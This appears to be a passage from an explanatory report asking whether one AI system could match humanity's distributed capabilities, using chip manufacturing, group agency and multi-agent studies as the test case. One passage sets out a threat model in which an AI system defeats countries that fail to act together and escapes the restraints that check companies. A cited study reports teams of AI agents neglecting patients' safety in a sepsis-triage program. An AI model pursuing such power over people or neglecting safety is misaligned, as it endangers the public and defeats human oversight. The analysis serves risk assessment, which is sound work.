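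Later research has cast doubt on how general this factor is. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) combined 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for it. How members worked together predicted *c* best, followed by individual skill. But Woolley co-wrote the paper, and the analysis covered only the team's own studies. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) reviewed research from several teams and found that Woolley and affiliated researchers had reproduced the factor in every attempt, while every independent attempt had partly or completely failed. The correlation between *c* and performance on a separate task averaged 0.26 across eight samples, which accounts for only about 7% of the differences between groups. Around 80% of the studies were too small to detect such relationships reliably.

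Critics of the collective intelligence factor also disagree about what should replace it. Bates and Gupta (2016), in *Smart groups of smart people*, attributed collective intelligence mainly to members' IQ, which accounted for about 80% of the differences between their groups. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, tested 85 students in 29 groups and found two factors instead of one, but the sample is too small to be conclusive.

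Even if Woolley and colleagues are right, their result tells us little about whether groups are superintelligent. A high *c* means a group is better than other groups, not that it is better than a brilliant individual. The groups also had at most five members, who could all talk to one another, whereas most people who help make a chip will never meet. The experiments do support the more modest claim that what a group achieves can depend on how its members interact as well as on who they are. Humanity's combined ability is therefore not fixed by the number of people and how clever they are.

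### Whether humanity is an agent at all

The humanity-level definition compares a system with humanity as if the two were competing agents. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have worked out what it takes for a group to be an agent in its own right. In *Five elements of group agency* (2023), Pettit starts with a simple robot that stands fallen bottles and glasses upright. It counts as an agent because it has a goal, detects how things are, and adjusts its actions when the objects or their positions change.

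He contrasts this with a group of strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. They act together, but they are not a group agent. If the child had instead been in danger on a crumbling cliff, nothing about the group would determine what it would do. The strangers have a plan for this one rescue but no procedure for making further plans. Companies, churches, clubs and states have such a procedure.

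Pettit's other conditions explain how such a procedure works. Members must knowingly go along with their roles, though not necessarily willingly, since someone might take a job only to avoid starvation. They also need a voice that settles what the group wants and believes, either a spokesperson they accept as an authority or a voice they construct together. The group can then make commitments and keep them.

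Forming a shared position is harder than it sounds. Suppose three governments vote on an AI system, and all agree that they should act if and only if the system is dangerous and they can stop it.

| | Is it dangerous? | Can we stop it? | Should we act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Government B | Yes | No | No |
| Government C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

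Each government is consistent, but a majority believes that the system is dangerous, a majority believes that they can stop it, and a majority votes not to act. List and Pettit proved that this problem goes beyond majority voting. A review of their book *Group Agency* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists the four conditions they set for any rule that combines members' views. The rule must work whatever consistent views the members hold, give the group consistent views, treat all members equally, and settle every question in the same way. No rule can meet all four when the questions are linked like these. Real organisations give one up, for example by letting a chief executive decide.

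Humanity has no chief executive and no procedure that all eight billion people accept. It contains many group agents, including states and companies, but by Pettit's test it is a population rather than an agent. At its best it behaves somewhat like the people on the beach, as when governments agreed to phase out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer.

Humanity can make chips without having goals as a group, but the lack of such goals matters a great deal in a conflict. Suppose ten countries each have a strength of 1, strengths add up, and an AI system has a strength of 3. The system is far weaker than all ten together, but it can defeat any one country, or any two that join forces. Four countries could stop it if they agreed to act in time. A system could therefore be much less capable than all of humanity combined and still defeat humanity if countries don't act together. People who start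 worrying about control only once AI meets the humanity-level definition may start too late.

However, a population can sometimes restrain a powerful member without having a plan or acting as a single agent. Yudkowsky notes that companies face rivals, governments, trading partners and public opinion, and that a chief executive who breaks the law may be punished personally. These restraints work partly because everyone involved thinks at about the same speed and no company is far cleverer than all the others. He expects that an advanced AI might break both conditions. But the AI would also have to act as a single agent, and a million copies with no shared goals or way of settling disagreements would not.

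## Why making a computer chip takes thousands of people

A computer chip is a small piece of silicon with an electric circuit built into it. The circuit consists mainly of transistors, tiny switches that turn a current on or off. Nvidia's AI processor Blackwell has 208 billion of them, and its successor Rubin has 336 billion, according to Tech Briefs' *CES 2026* (2026). No company makes such a chip by itself. Nvidia designs it, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures it using machines from many suppliers. The best-known supplier, the Dutch company ASML, buys most of its own parts from other firms.

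### From design to finished chip

Designers begin by describing in code what the circuit should do. Software converts the description into transistors and wires and arranges them on the chip. Engineers then run simulations to check that the circuit behaves as intended, and other programs check that the layout meets the manufacturer's rules, such as how close together two wires can be. A mistake that these checks miss can delay the chip by months, because the designers may not discover it until the first chips come back from the factory.

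A chip with 208 billion transistors has too many to draw one at a time, so designers assemble much of it from ready-made blocks. By 2025, TSMC and its partners offered about 93,000 of these blocks for TSMC's old and new manufacturing processes. The design software comes from a few specialised companies. Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* puts American firms' share of that market at 96%, using industry data from around 2021.

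The finished design goes to a mask maker. A mask is a plate that carries an enlarged pattern for one layer of the chip, which a printing machine shrinks onto the silicon. Light blurs such fine patterns. ASML's *Strategic report*, in its 2025 annual report, compares this to drawing a fine line with a broad watercolour brush. Engineers therefore simulate the optics and chemistry and distort the pattern on the mask in advance so that it prints correctly. Mask makers also inspect and repair each mask, since a flaw in it could appear on every chip printed with it.

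Meanwhile, other companies prepare the silicon. According to the University of Illinois' *Computer creation and supply chains*, they start with a material such as sand, turn the silicon into a gas and then back into a solid. The solid must be 99.999999999% pure, with at most one foreign atom in every hundred billion. They melt this silicon, let it solidify slowly into one huge crystal, and slice it into thin discs called wafers. Five companies in Japan, Taiwan, Germany and South Korea produce the vast majority of the crystals.

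At the fab, workers and machines build the circuit on the wafer one layer at a time. ASML lists seven steps for each layer:

1. Deposit a film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material.
2. Coat the wafer with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light.
3. Project the mask's pattern onto the photoresist, which is the lithography step.
4. Bake and develop the wafer to fix the pattern.
5. Etch away the excess material with reactive gases.
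6. If the layer needs it, fire charged atoms into the silicon to change its electrical properties. Engineers call this doping.
7. Strip off the remaining photoresist.

The fab then starts again with the next layer. Turning a bare wafer into finished chips takes hundreds of steps and up to six months. Different companies make the machines for different steps. In Lin's data, two Japanese firms, Screen and Tokyo Electron, had 96% of the market for the most advanced photoresist-coating machines, and two American firms had 91% of the market for one type of deposition machine.

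After the last layer, the manufacturer cuts the wafer into pieces called dies and tests them to find the good ones. A film in *NVIDIA at COMPUTEX 2025* (2025), a presentation by Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, shows the remaining stages for Blackwell. TSMC and two packaging companies attach 32 dies and 128 stacks of memory to another silicon wafer, whose wiring connects them. I-Connect007 reported that each finished package contains two dies and eight memory stacks, so the wafer holds enough for 16 packages. The testing company KYEC then runs each package in an oven at 125 °C for several hours. At Foxconn, robots place more than 10,000 components on each circuit board, and technicians assemble the boards into a rack with 1.2 million components.

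These stages can happen in places far apart. TSMC has begun making Blackwell wafers in Arizona, but I-Connect007 reported that the wafers would probably still go to Taiwan for packaging until a packaging plant opened in Arizona in 2027 or 2028.

### Printing with extreme-ultraviolet light

The finest layers need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, and ASML is the only company that makes the machines. The reason for using this light is a formula called the Rayleigh criterion, which gives the width of the smallest feature that a machine can print:

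$$CD = k_1 \frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

- CD, the critical dimension, is the width of that feature.
- λ (lambda) is the wavelength of the light.
- NA, the numerical aperture, measures how well the optics gather and focus the light.
- k₁ is a factor that depends on the rest of the process.

Suppose k₁ is 0.3. An older deep-ultraviolet machine with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre) and an aperture of 1.35 can print features about 43 nanometres wide. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so a machine with an aperture of only 0.33 can print features about 12 nanometres wide. ASML's newest machines have an aperture of 0.55, which reduces the width to about 7 nanometres. A fab can also print finer patterns with the older machines by exposing the same layer several times through different masks, but this adds steps and makes the patterns harder to align.

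Producing the light is hard. According to ASML, a generator inside the machine shoots droplets of molten tin through a chamber at 70 metres per second. Each droplet is about 30 micrometres wide, narrower than most human hairs. A weak laser pulse flattens it into a pancake shape, giving the next pulse a larger target. The second, much stronger pulse vaporises the tin into plasma, a gas of charged particles that gives off EUV light. ASML puts the temperature at about 500,000 kelvin, and World of Photonics at 220,000 °C. Either would be dozens of times hotter than the surface of the sun.

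The machine repeats this about 50,000 times a second. ASML's widely used NXE:3800E prints 220 wafers an hour, so at that rate it would use roughly 800,000 droplets to print one layer on one wafer. heise online's *EUV Lithography* describes ASML's plan to double the number of droplets and hit each one three times.

A curved mirror collects the light and sends it towards the mask. Glass lenses would absorb the light, so the machine uses mirrors with many thin reflective coatings. Air would absorb it too, and IEEE's *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* explains that the whole path from source to wafer therefore has to be nearly a vacuum. If each mirror reflected 70% of the light, ten in a row would pass on only about 3%. Removing one mirror would then let through 43% more light. This helps explain why the optics company Zeiss worked to reduce the number of mirrors in one part of the newest machines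 from four to three.

The exploding tin also splashes, and according to Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner*, a stream of gas protects the collector mirror by turning stray tin into gaseous compounds and carrying them away. The mirror typically lasts well over a year. Other mirrors direct the light onto the mask and then project a smaller version of the pattern onto the photoresist. The machine then moves the wafer slightly and prints the next area.

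ASML developed all of this with partners. The German company Trumpf makes the lasers, Zeiss makes the mirrors, and the Fraunhofer research institute for optics helped develop the system. ASML still took more than 30 years to get from the concept to a machine that could print chips commercially.

### How many people, companies and steps

Many popular figures about chip production come from a 2022 briefing by the European Parliamentary Research Service. According to the briefing, production involves more than 1,000 steps, about 70 border crossings, around 300 inputs and more than 50 classes of equipment. The table compares these figures with later ones from ASML, TSMC, Nvidia and Manufacturing Dive (2026). Vera Rubin is the computer system that Nvidia builds around its Rubin processors.

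| | 2022 briefing | Later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | More than 1,000 | Hundreds, from wafer to finished chips (ASML) |
| Time | – | Up to six months (ASML) |
| Suppliers | Up to 16,000 for one large firm | 5,100 for ASML (ASML); hundreds of partners for Vera Rubin (NVIDIA) |
| Places | About 70 border crossings | More than 350 factories in 30 countries for Vera Rubin (NVIDIA) |
| Staff | – | More than 90,000 at TSMC (TSMC) and 44,000 at ASML (ASML) |
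| Cost | About $20 billion for an advanced fab | $165 billion for TSMC's Arizona plan, including six fabs (Manufacturing Dive) |

The later figures measure different things, so they don't show that chips have become easier to make. ASML counts the steps from wafer to finished chips, while the briefing covers production as a whole. The Vera Rubin figures are for a whole rack, which has nearly 2 million components according to DIGITIMES's *How Nvidia turned Computex into its own annual coronation* (2026). Many of the 350 factories probably make things like cables and cooling parts. For advanced chips themselves, the 274 companies in ETO's *Five quick takeaways on the chip supply chain* may be a better minimum, though that count comes from a simplified map of the industry.

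Costs are similarly hard to compare. Dividing the Arizona budget by six gives $27.5 billion per fab, but the budget also covers packaging plants and a research centre. The briefing's estimate that Taiwan had 92% of the world's most advanced manufacturing capacity is out of date, because TSMC has since started producing advanced chips in Arizona.

TSMC and ASML together employ more than 134,000 people, but each chip takes very little of their time. In 2025 TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers, or about one product for every seven employees. Its fabs could process more than 17 million wafers a year. If its 90,000 employees each work 2,000 hours a year and the fabs run at full capacity, TSMC uses about 11 hours of labour per wafer, and a wafer usually holds many chips. This average includes many older, simpler chips and leaves out the suppliers' work. But it shows that thousands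 of people are needed mainly to make production possible. Once they have built the fabs and worked out the process, an extra chip takes little labour.

### More than one head, lifetime or place

Several obstacles prevent one person from doing all this work, and removing one would leave the others. The most obvious is how much that person would have to know. In his 2015 book *Why Information Grows*, the physicist César Hidalgo used the term "personbyte" for the most knowledge and know-how that one person can hold. Making a product that requires more than one personbyte takes a team, or a network of companies if it requires more than a single company can hold.

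TSMC registered 656,387 trade secrets between 2013 and 2025. Someone who read one every ten minutes as a full-time job would need about 55 years to finish, and would still not know how to build an EUV machine. Many of these secrets are probably minor or out of date, so the number is only a rough guide to how much knowledge chipmaking takes. The personbyte isn't a real unit of measurement either, and nobody knows how many a Blackwell chip requires.

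People also don't need to understand everything they use. A designer can put a ready-made memory block into a chip without knowing how it works inside. This greatly reduces what each person has to know, but someone still has to understand the block well enough to make and fix it.

Even a person with a perfect memory would not have enough time to make a modern chip alone. According to *NVIDIA at CES 2026* (2026), Rev's transcript of Huang's presentation that January, the first Vera Rubin rack took 15,000 engineer-years from the start of design, or 375 careers of 40 years each. That total covers six new chips and the rack around them. If each chip accounted for a sixth of it, one chip would still take more than 60 careers, not counting the work of developing TSMC's manufacturing process or ASML's machines.

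Production also has to happen in many places at once, mostly because of the volume. If wafers spent an average of three months in TSMC's fabs and the fabs ran at full capacity, more than four million would be in progress at any moment. Someone who wanted only one wafer could process it one step at a time, but the air filters, vacuum pumps, power supply and gas lines would still all have to keep working together, and someone would have to respond when one of them failed.

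The work is spread over 30 countries because of specialisation, subsidies, wages and historical accident, not physical necessity. A single organisation could in principle do all of it on one site, although ETO notes that even the richest countries are far from self-reliant in advanced chips.

### Know-how that nobody has written down

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain from practice and have not written down, or could not easily write down. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in his 1966 book *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can recognise a friend's face in a crowd but couldn't describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same. A technician might notice that a machine sounds wrong before any instrument shows a fault.

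Intel's policy for opening new fabs suggests that much of chipmaking is hard to put into a manual. The policy, called Copy Exactly, required each new fab to match the one where Intel's engineers had developed the process, including the equipment, the settings and small physical details that might affect the result. If the engineers had known precisely which details mattered, they could have saved money by copying only those.

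Copy Exactly isn't quite evidence of tacit knowledge, which is the ability to do something without being able to explain it. Perhaps nobody knows, even tacitly, why one fab works better than another. The policy also shows that people can get around this problem by reproducing a process they don't fully understand. But they need a working example to copy, so the policy doesn't help whoever has to build the first one.

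ASML's experience with its older machines is better evidence. It introduced the PAS 5500 lithography machine in the early 1990s, and nearly all PAS 5500s are still in use. ASML wants to keep them running until at least 2035, but its experienced engineers are retiring and taking their knowledge with them. The company has had to recover old documentation and reverse-engineer some of its own technology. The retirements would have mattered much less if the original documents had contained everything. But the work suggests that a company can regain at least some lost know-how by studying the machines.

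Silicon crystals are a harder case to interpret. The University of Illinois says that the way to make them is widely understood but so sensitive to small details that only a few companies have mastered it. Lin describes the furnaces and cutting machines as relatively simple, but using them well could still take skill that is hard to acquire. This tacit knowledge may be one reason why five companies dominate the market. Other possible reasons are that a new company would have to invest a great deal before it had any customers, and that fabs have little reason to risk their production on an unproven supplier.

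Tacit knowledge can also become explicit. Through its trade secret registry, TSMC encourages employees to record what they have learned, and whatever they record adequately no longer exists only in their heads. Whether an AI system could learn the rest is a separate question.

### Facts that nobody has in one place

Chip production depends partly on knowledge that has nothing to do with engineering. A supplier knows one of its machines is idle this week, and a shipping agent knows a ship has room for another container. In his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek described this as knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". He argued that a central planner could never collect it all in time to use it, because it is scattered among millions of people and keeps changing.

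Hayek's solution was the price system, and his main example was tin, which is also the metal in ASML's light source. If a tin mine closes, or someone finds a profitable new use for tin, the price rises. People who use tin for other purposes then use less of it or switch to something else, and mines elsewhere produce more. Almost none of them need to know what happened, because they can adjust by looking only at the price.

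Leonard Read, who founded an American free-market think tank, made a similar argument in his 1958 essay *I, Pencil*. Its narrator is a pencil, which describes the loggers, miners, factory workers and sailors behind its wood, graphite and paint. Pencils get made even though nobody knows how to make a whole one and nobody is in charge of all these people.

If this is true of a pencil, it is even more true of Blackwell. But Read counts even the people who grow the coffee that the loggers drink, and by that standard almost any product takes a huge number of people. A loaf of bread from a supermarket takes thousands, although one person with some land and a stone oven could make bread. Read's argument shows that people do rely on one another to make a product, but not that they have to. The list of people would be shorter for a machine, which would not need the coffee growers.

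Prices also coordinate less of the chip industry than Hayek's tin example suggests. Zeiss could not learn from a price what shape to make a mirror. ASML says it buys about 80% of its materials and parts, and it works with suppliers on their designs before production starts. It plans its machines around its customers' future products. TSMC shares detailed technical files with chip designers and had supplied more than 58,000 of these files by 2025. When Chinese restrictions threatened the supply of rare-earth magnets, ASML set up a team to follow the rules and find out which suppliers were at risk. Prices help determine who gets scarce tin and how much they use, but people still have to talk to one another to make an EUV machine.

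Hayek and Read showed that a group can make something that no member fully understands, but they did not show that no mind could understand the whole. Hayek's point about scattered facts is a bigger problem for a planner than Read's point about ignorance, because the planner, however intelligent, would still need someone or something on the spot to report that a machine was idle. Even if an AI system knew all the engineering, it would still be an open question whether it could gather enough of these facts to coordinate production without prices.

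### A thousand steps that all have to work

The number of steps matters because a mistake in any of them can ruin the chip. If each of *n* steps works with probability *p*, and failures are independent of one another, the chance that they all work is

$$p^n$$

If 1,000 steps each work independently 99.9% of the time, the chance that all of them work is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37%. If each works 99.99% of the time, the chance rises to about 90%. If each works only 99% of the time, which would be excellent in most jobs, it falls to about 1 in 23,000.

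Real fabs don't wait until the end to discover their mistakes. Suppose that after each step an inspector catches a fraction *c* of the failures, and that workers can then redo the step once. A step now succeeds if it works the first time, or if it fails, the inspector notices and the second attempt works. Its new chance of success is

$$p + (1-p)\,c\,p$$

The table shows what happens if the inspector catches 99% of failures.

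| Chance that each attempt works | All 1,000 steps work, no inspection | All 1,000 steps work, with inspection and one retry |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | About 0.004% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 37% | 98.9% |
| 99.99% | 90% | 99.9% |

Inspection can make a process that would almost always fail fairly reliable, but only if the inspector catches nearly all failures. If each attempt works 99% of the time and the inspector catches only 90% of failures, the chance of success falls from 82% to 34%.

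Some steps also can't be redone. If the pattern in the photoresist is misaligned, a fab can strip off the photoresist and print the pattern again, but it can't put back silicon it has wrongly etched away. If workers can redo only half of the 1,000 steps, the chance of finishing successfully with 99% reliability and the better inspector is about 0.6%. The irreversible steps have to work almost every time, which is one reason fabs measure the photoresist pattern before etching as well as the finished pattern afterwards.

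Measurements can also prevent failures. ASML's software uses them to correct the lithography machine's settings for each exposure, which raises *p*. One of ASML's newer inspection machines scans a wafer with 25 electron beams and can reveal problems up to a month and a half before the electrical tests at the end of production would. Without it, a fab might spend that time repeating the same mistake on thousands of wafers.

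The simple formula is also too pessimistic because it treats a wafer as a single product, when a speck of dust usually ruins only one die. A fab where 37% of dies worked could discard the rest and sell the good ones at a higher price. But failures are often not independent. A badly adjusted machine can spoil every die on a wafer, and on the next wafer too.

These numbers help explain why so many people specialise so narrowly. Getting one step from 99.9% to 99.99% might take a team years, and it makes little difference to the finished chip unless other teams do the same for the other steps. The numbers are also another reason why a high average score, like Legg and Hutter's, doesn't show that a machine can make chips, since a machine that always fails at one step in 1,000 can't make them.

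### A simple chip and a leading-edge one

An individual can make a simple computer chip. In 2018 Sam Zeloof, a high-school student in New Jersey, made a working one with six transistors in his parents' garage. By 2021 he had made another with about 100 transistors, though Blackwell has about two billion times as many. Zeloof did the patterning, etching and doping himself, but he used second-hand equipment and silicon that other people had purified, so he wasn't working alone in Read's sense.

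Small groups can get much further if they only do the design. TSMC runs a programme that lets university researchers design circuits and have them made in its fabs, and in 2025 it extended the programme to one of its advanced processes. A professor and a few students can design a fairly sophisticated chip because tens of thousands of other people do the rest.

Chips vary widely in complexity, from those made in a garage to Blackwell. ASML notes that manufacturers can make the simplest chips with mature lithography machines, while the most complex need EUV. ASML's PAS 5500 machines from the 1990s still produce around two-thirds of the components in devices such as the latest smartphones. Fairly advanced chips don't always need EUV either. Lin points out that the Chinese company SMIC reportedly made chips for Huawei's phones with older deep-ultraviolet machines, using a process about two generations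 behind the best at the time.

The equipment needed to make chips depends on how many are wanted as well as on their quality. Some machines can draw a pattern directly onto a wafer without a mask, usually with a beam of electrons. They are far too slow for mass production but useful for prototypes. Someone who wanted a handful of chips could therefore skip the masks and much of the equipment that a fab needs to produce millions, but would still need the pure silicon and the know-how.

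The chip argument is impressive only if it refers to leading-edge chips, since one talented teenager, Zeloof, made simpler ones in a well-equipped garage. But a system might not need leading-edge chips to keep itself running. It could replace a worn-out processor with several slower ones of an older design and use more electricity, as long as it could make enough of them.

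## Whether one system could do the thinking and the coordinating

Making a leading-edge chip takes thousands of people, partly because nobody has the memory or the time to do all the thinking alone. An AI system need not have either limit, and it can run many copies of itself to work in many places at once. One system might therefore be able to design a chip, plan its production and decide what every machine should do, even if people or robots still had to move the wafers. But the copies can interfere with one another's work, as people do.

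### When one system is many copies

If a million copies of a model can count as one system, as Genewein and colleagues allow, why don't TSMC's 90,000 employees? One difference is that a company that wants a second lithography engineer has to find one or spend years training one, while a second copy of a model only requires more computing power and knows everything the first one knew when it was copied. Copies also start with the same tendencies, though they can diverge once they have different instructions and experiences. For the chip argument, it seems reasonable to call copies one system if they share what they know and follow a common plan. Copies that ignore one another would fail that test, and a well-run company would partly meet it.

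Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds, all of which grow as computers improve. The table shows them next to the reasons people divide up the work of making a chip.

| Advantage | What it allows | Reason for dividing the work that it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Faster input and output | A model can take in several books in seconds | Nobody has time to read everything relevant |
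| Faster thinking | More computing power speeds up a line of reasoning or runs more of them at once | No career is long enough |
| Larger memory | A model can memorise large parts of the internet | Nobody can hold all the knowledge |
| Moving between computers | A system can outlast the machine it started on | Experts retire and take their knowledge with them |
| Exact copying | Each copy starts with everything the original had learned | Specialists take years to train, and nobody can be in two places at once |
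| Shared experience | Copies can exchange full records of their work, or even the changes that learning made to their numbers | Workers have to explain to one another what they have learned |

A model that read one document a second could get through TSMC's registered trade secrets in less than eight days, while a person would need 55 years. It might still be bad at running a fab, because it could read about a skill without acquiring it.

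Sharing experience has a similar limit. Genewein and colleagues note that watching what someone else did can be too little to learn from, because the record may not show what caused what. Suppose a log shows that one copy always adjusts a valve shortly before the wafers improve. Another copy can't tell from the log whether the adjustment helped or whether the first copy was reacting to something that would have improved the wafers anyway. It may have to adjust the valve itself to find out.

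Being alike also makes copies worse at checking one another's work. If two people inspect a design and each independently catches 90% of the mistakes, together they catch 99%. If the second inspector is a copy of the first and misses exactly the same mistakes, the pair catches only 90%. Real copies probably fall in between, since they can be given different instructions. Human groups benefit from their members' different skills and backgrounds, and Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how far copies of one model can gain the same benefit.

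A single agent may not need specialists. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) found that one agent with a library of skills could do nearly as well as a team of specialists, at much lower cost. This stopped working once the library passed a certain size, mainly because the agent confused similar skills. Sorting the skills into groups helped. Such an agent could struggle in a fab, where many of the hundreds of steps are slight variations on the same few procedures.

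### Person-years, waiting and pairs

Suppose it takes 10,000 people five years, or 50,000 person-years, to develop a new chip and the process for making it. One copy of an AI system that was as able as any of these people and thought 100 times as fast would need 500 years. A thousand copies would need six months, if they could divide the work perfectly and never had to wait for anything.

If the work can't be divided perfectly because some tasks have to follow others, this adds at most 18 days to the six months, as long as no copy sits idle while a task is ready. The people finished in five years, so no chain of tasks that had to happen in order can have taken them longer than that. At 100 times the speed, a five-year chain takes 18 days.

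Waiting for physical processes is a bigger problem. A wafer can take six months to go through a fab. If the project needs two rounds of test chips, one after the other, and the copies have nothing useful to do in the meantime, the total rises from six months to 18 months. Making the copies ten times faster would cut the thinking from six months to 18 days, but the project would still take more than a year.

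The sum also leaves out the cost of coordination. The number of pairs among *n* workers is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

so 10,000 workers form about 50 million pairs, any of whom might need to talk. Companies avoid this with a hierarchy. If each manager has ten direct reports, 10,000 workers need 1,111 managers, and a message between two workers in distant departments passes through seven of them. Each one can delay the message or leave something out.

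A thousand fast copies form only about 500,000 pairs, about a hundredth as many as the 10,000 people form. They might also need fewer layers of management. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could almost literally talk to every employee. A human boss would need 167 of the week's 168 hours to give each of 10,000 workers one minute. A boss who thought and communicated 100 times as fast would need less than two hours, provided the workers could keep up.

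### What teams of agents have done

OpenAI has already run a team about as large as the one in this example. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how about 10,000 agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit. They finished 88 hours after the first agents started, or about 100 agent-years of work. They sent one another 2.7 million messages, roughly three per agent per hour. If each message went to a single recipient, at most about one in 18 pairs of agents could have communicated directly.

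The work was fairly cheap. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated on his blog that the 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text) the agents wrote on all the problems they attempted would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, the 130 billion tokens for the fluid problem would cost $6.5 million, or about $65,000 per agent-year. These estimates are rough because OpenAI used a more capable internal model and hasn't published what it costs to run.

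The agents did the mathematics, but people did some of the managing. They chose the problems and gave different groups of agents different versions of them. When about 100 agents solved a related problem in roughly 50 hours, OpenAI's staff moved agents from other problems to this one and showed them the solution. The staff later used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

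Mathematics also suits a large team better than chipmaking does, because only one group has to succeed. If 100 groups each have an independent 5% chance of finding a proof, the chance that at least one finds it is 99.4%. If 100 groups each have to make one part of a chip, with a 95% chance of getting it right, the chance that all the parts work is only 0.6%. A computer can also check a proof. GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to translate this one into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and verify it. Chip designers have good simulations but can't be sure a chip works until someone has made it.

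Controlled experiments suggest that the type of task matters more than the number of agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 set-ups, giving each team the same total computing budget as the single agent. In financial analysis, where agents could look into different sources at the same time, the best kind of team scored 0.631 on average, compared with 0.349 for a single agent. In planning tasks based on the game Minecraft, every kind of team scored lower than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. To make a stone wall, for example, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and crafted the wall. A team gave three agents a job each, although two of the jobs were unnecessary, and used much of its budget on messages.

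Adding agents also tended to lower performance on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. Mistakes spread furthest in teams whose members worked separately and pooled their answers, and a coordinator that checked the work reduced this a lot. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested teams of copies of one model. Once a team grew past its best size, its accuracy fell sharply on reasoning tasks and less on tasks that depended more on knowledge.

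Both experiments used models that are now well behind the best. The fixed budget in Kim and colleagues' study also matters less to a system that can buy more computing power. But even with better models and bigger budgets, three agents can't speed up three steps that have to happen in order. In chipmaking, agents could design the blocks of a chip in parallel, but they would have to learn from one test wafer before deciding what to change on the next.

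A team can also neglect a problem that each of its members would have dealt with if working alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude models to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Since 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, even a program that treated 27 of them and nobody else would have cost $1,445 per patient. No program could meet both targets, so the models had to choose between saving lives and saving money.

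Srinivasan and colleagues gave the task to single agents and to teams of nine copies, in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model they tested, the share of sepsis cases that the program caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team wrote it. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the two weakest. But more capable models didn't always have larger gaps. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

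The main cause in the sepsis task seems to have been diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, to discover that it missed sick patients, and to fix the problem when they found it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, though the evidence was weaker for the news task. Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one programmer in charge of the whole program's safety, with permission to change anyone's code, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first.

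The members of each team were copies of the same model, so differences in training can't explain why they did worse together. Being identical wasn't enough to make them act as one system. A chip project could have the same problem, since a fault often lies in how two blocks fit together, and the designers of each block may assume that it isn't theirs. But the remedy was only a change in instructions, and a system could make that change itself.

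### How much of chip design agents do

Chip design happens mostly on computers, so agents have advanced further there than in the rest of chipmaking. The best-documented case is an agent from the start-up Verkor. In March 2026, *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reported that the agent had turned a 219-word specification into a complete layout for a simple processor in 12 hours. In simulation, the processor was roughly as fast as an Intel Celeron from 2011. Some people in the industry pointed out that the underlying models' training data might have included similar designs.

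That objection doesn't apply to the design that Verkor described two months later. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reports that a team of agents designed a circuit that compresses the working memory of language models, using a method that Google had announced only that March. Krishna and colleagues knew of no existing hardware for the method. Over about 80 hours, the agents chose the overall structure, wrote the code, tested it and produced a layout for an FPGA, a type of chip that users can reconfigure after manufacture. The agents also found that one of their circuits calculated exponentials too inaccurately in some cases, and they replaced it.

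The agents had a lot of freedom, but people had decided what to build. About a page of instructions specified the target chip, the clock speed and the number format, and told the agents not to bother handling errors. The design was much smaller than a complete AI processor. Krishna and colleagues say that taking a new chip as far as manufacturing usually costs over $400 million and takes hundreds of people 18 to 36 months. A set of masks for one of the newest processes costs more than $30 million, so a missed mistake is expensive. The agents' layout has not been manufactured.

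According to OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), Jalapeño, its processor for running AI models, did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as leading competitors. AI explored possible designs, shortened the cycle of testing and revision, and improved the arithmetic circuits. OpenAI says the team went from initial design to tape-out, when designers release a chip for manufacturing, in nine months. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), who visited OpenAI's labs, counted about 16 months from the team's first hire, which is still very fast. OpenAI worked with the chip company Broadcom, and when the two companies unveiled the chip, Tom's Hardware noted that it was unclear how extensively they had used AI. Jalapeño shows that AI can contribute to an excellent chip, but it doesn't show how many engineers AI could replace.

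The companies that sell chip design software now offer agents too. Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* found that all the claims about the agents' speed came from the sellers or their customers. Older, trusted programs still check what the agents propose. Synopsys, one of the three largest of these companies, is launching agents that cover most stages from testing a design to preparing its masks. People still give final approval, according to Tom's Hardware's *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*.

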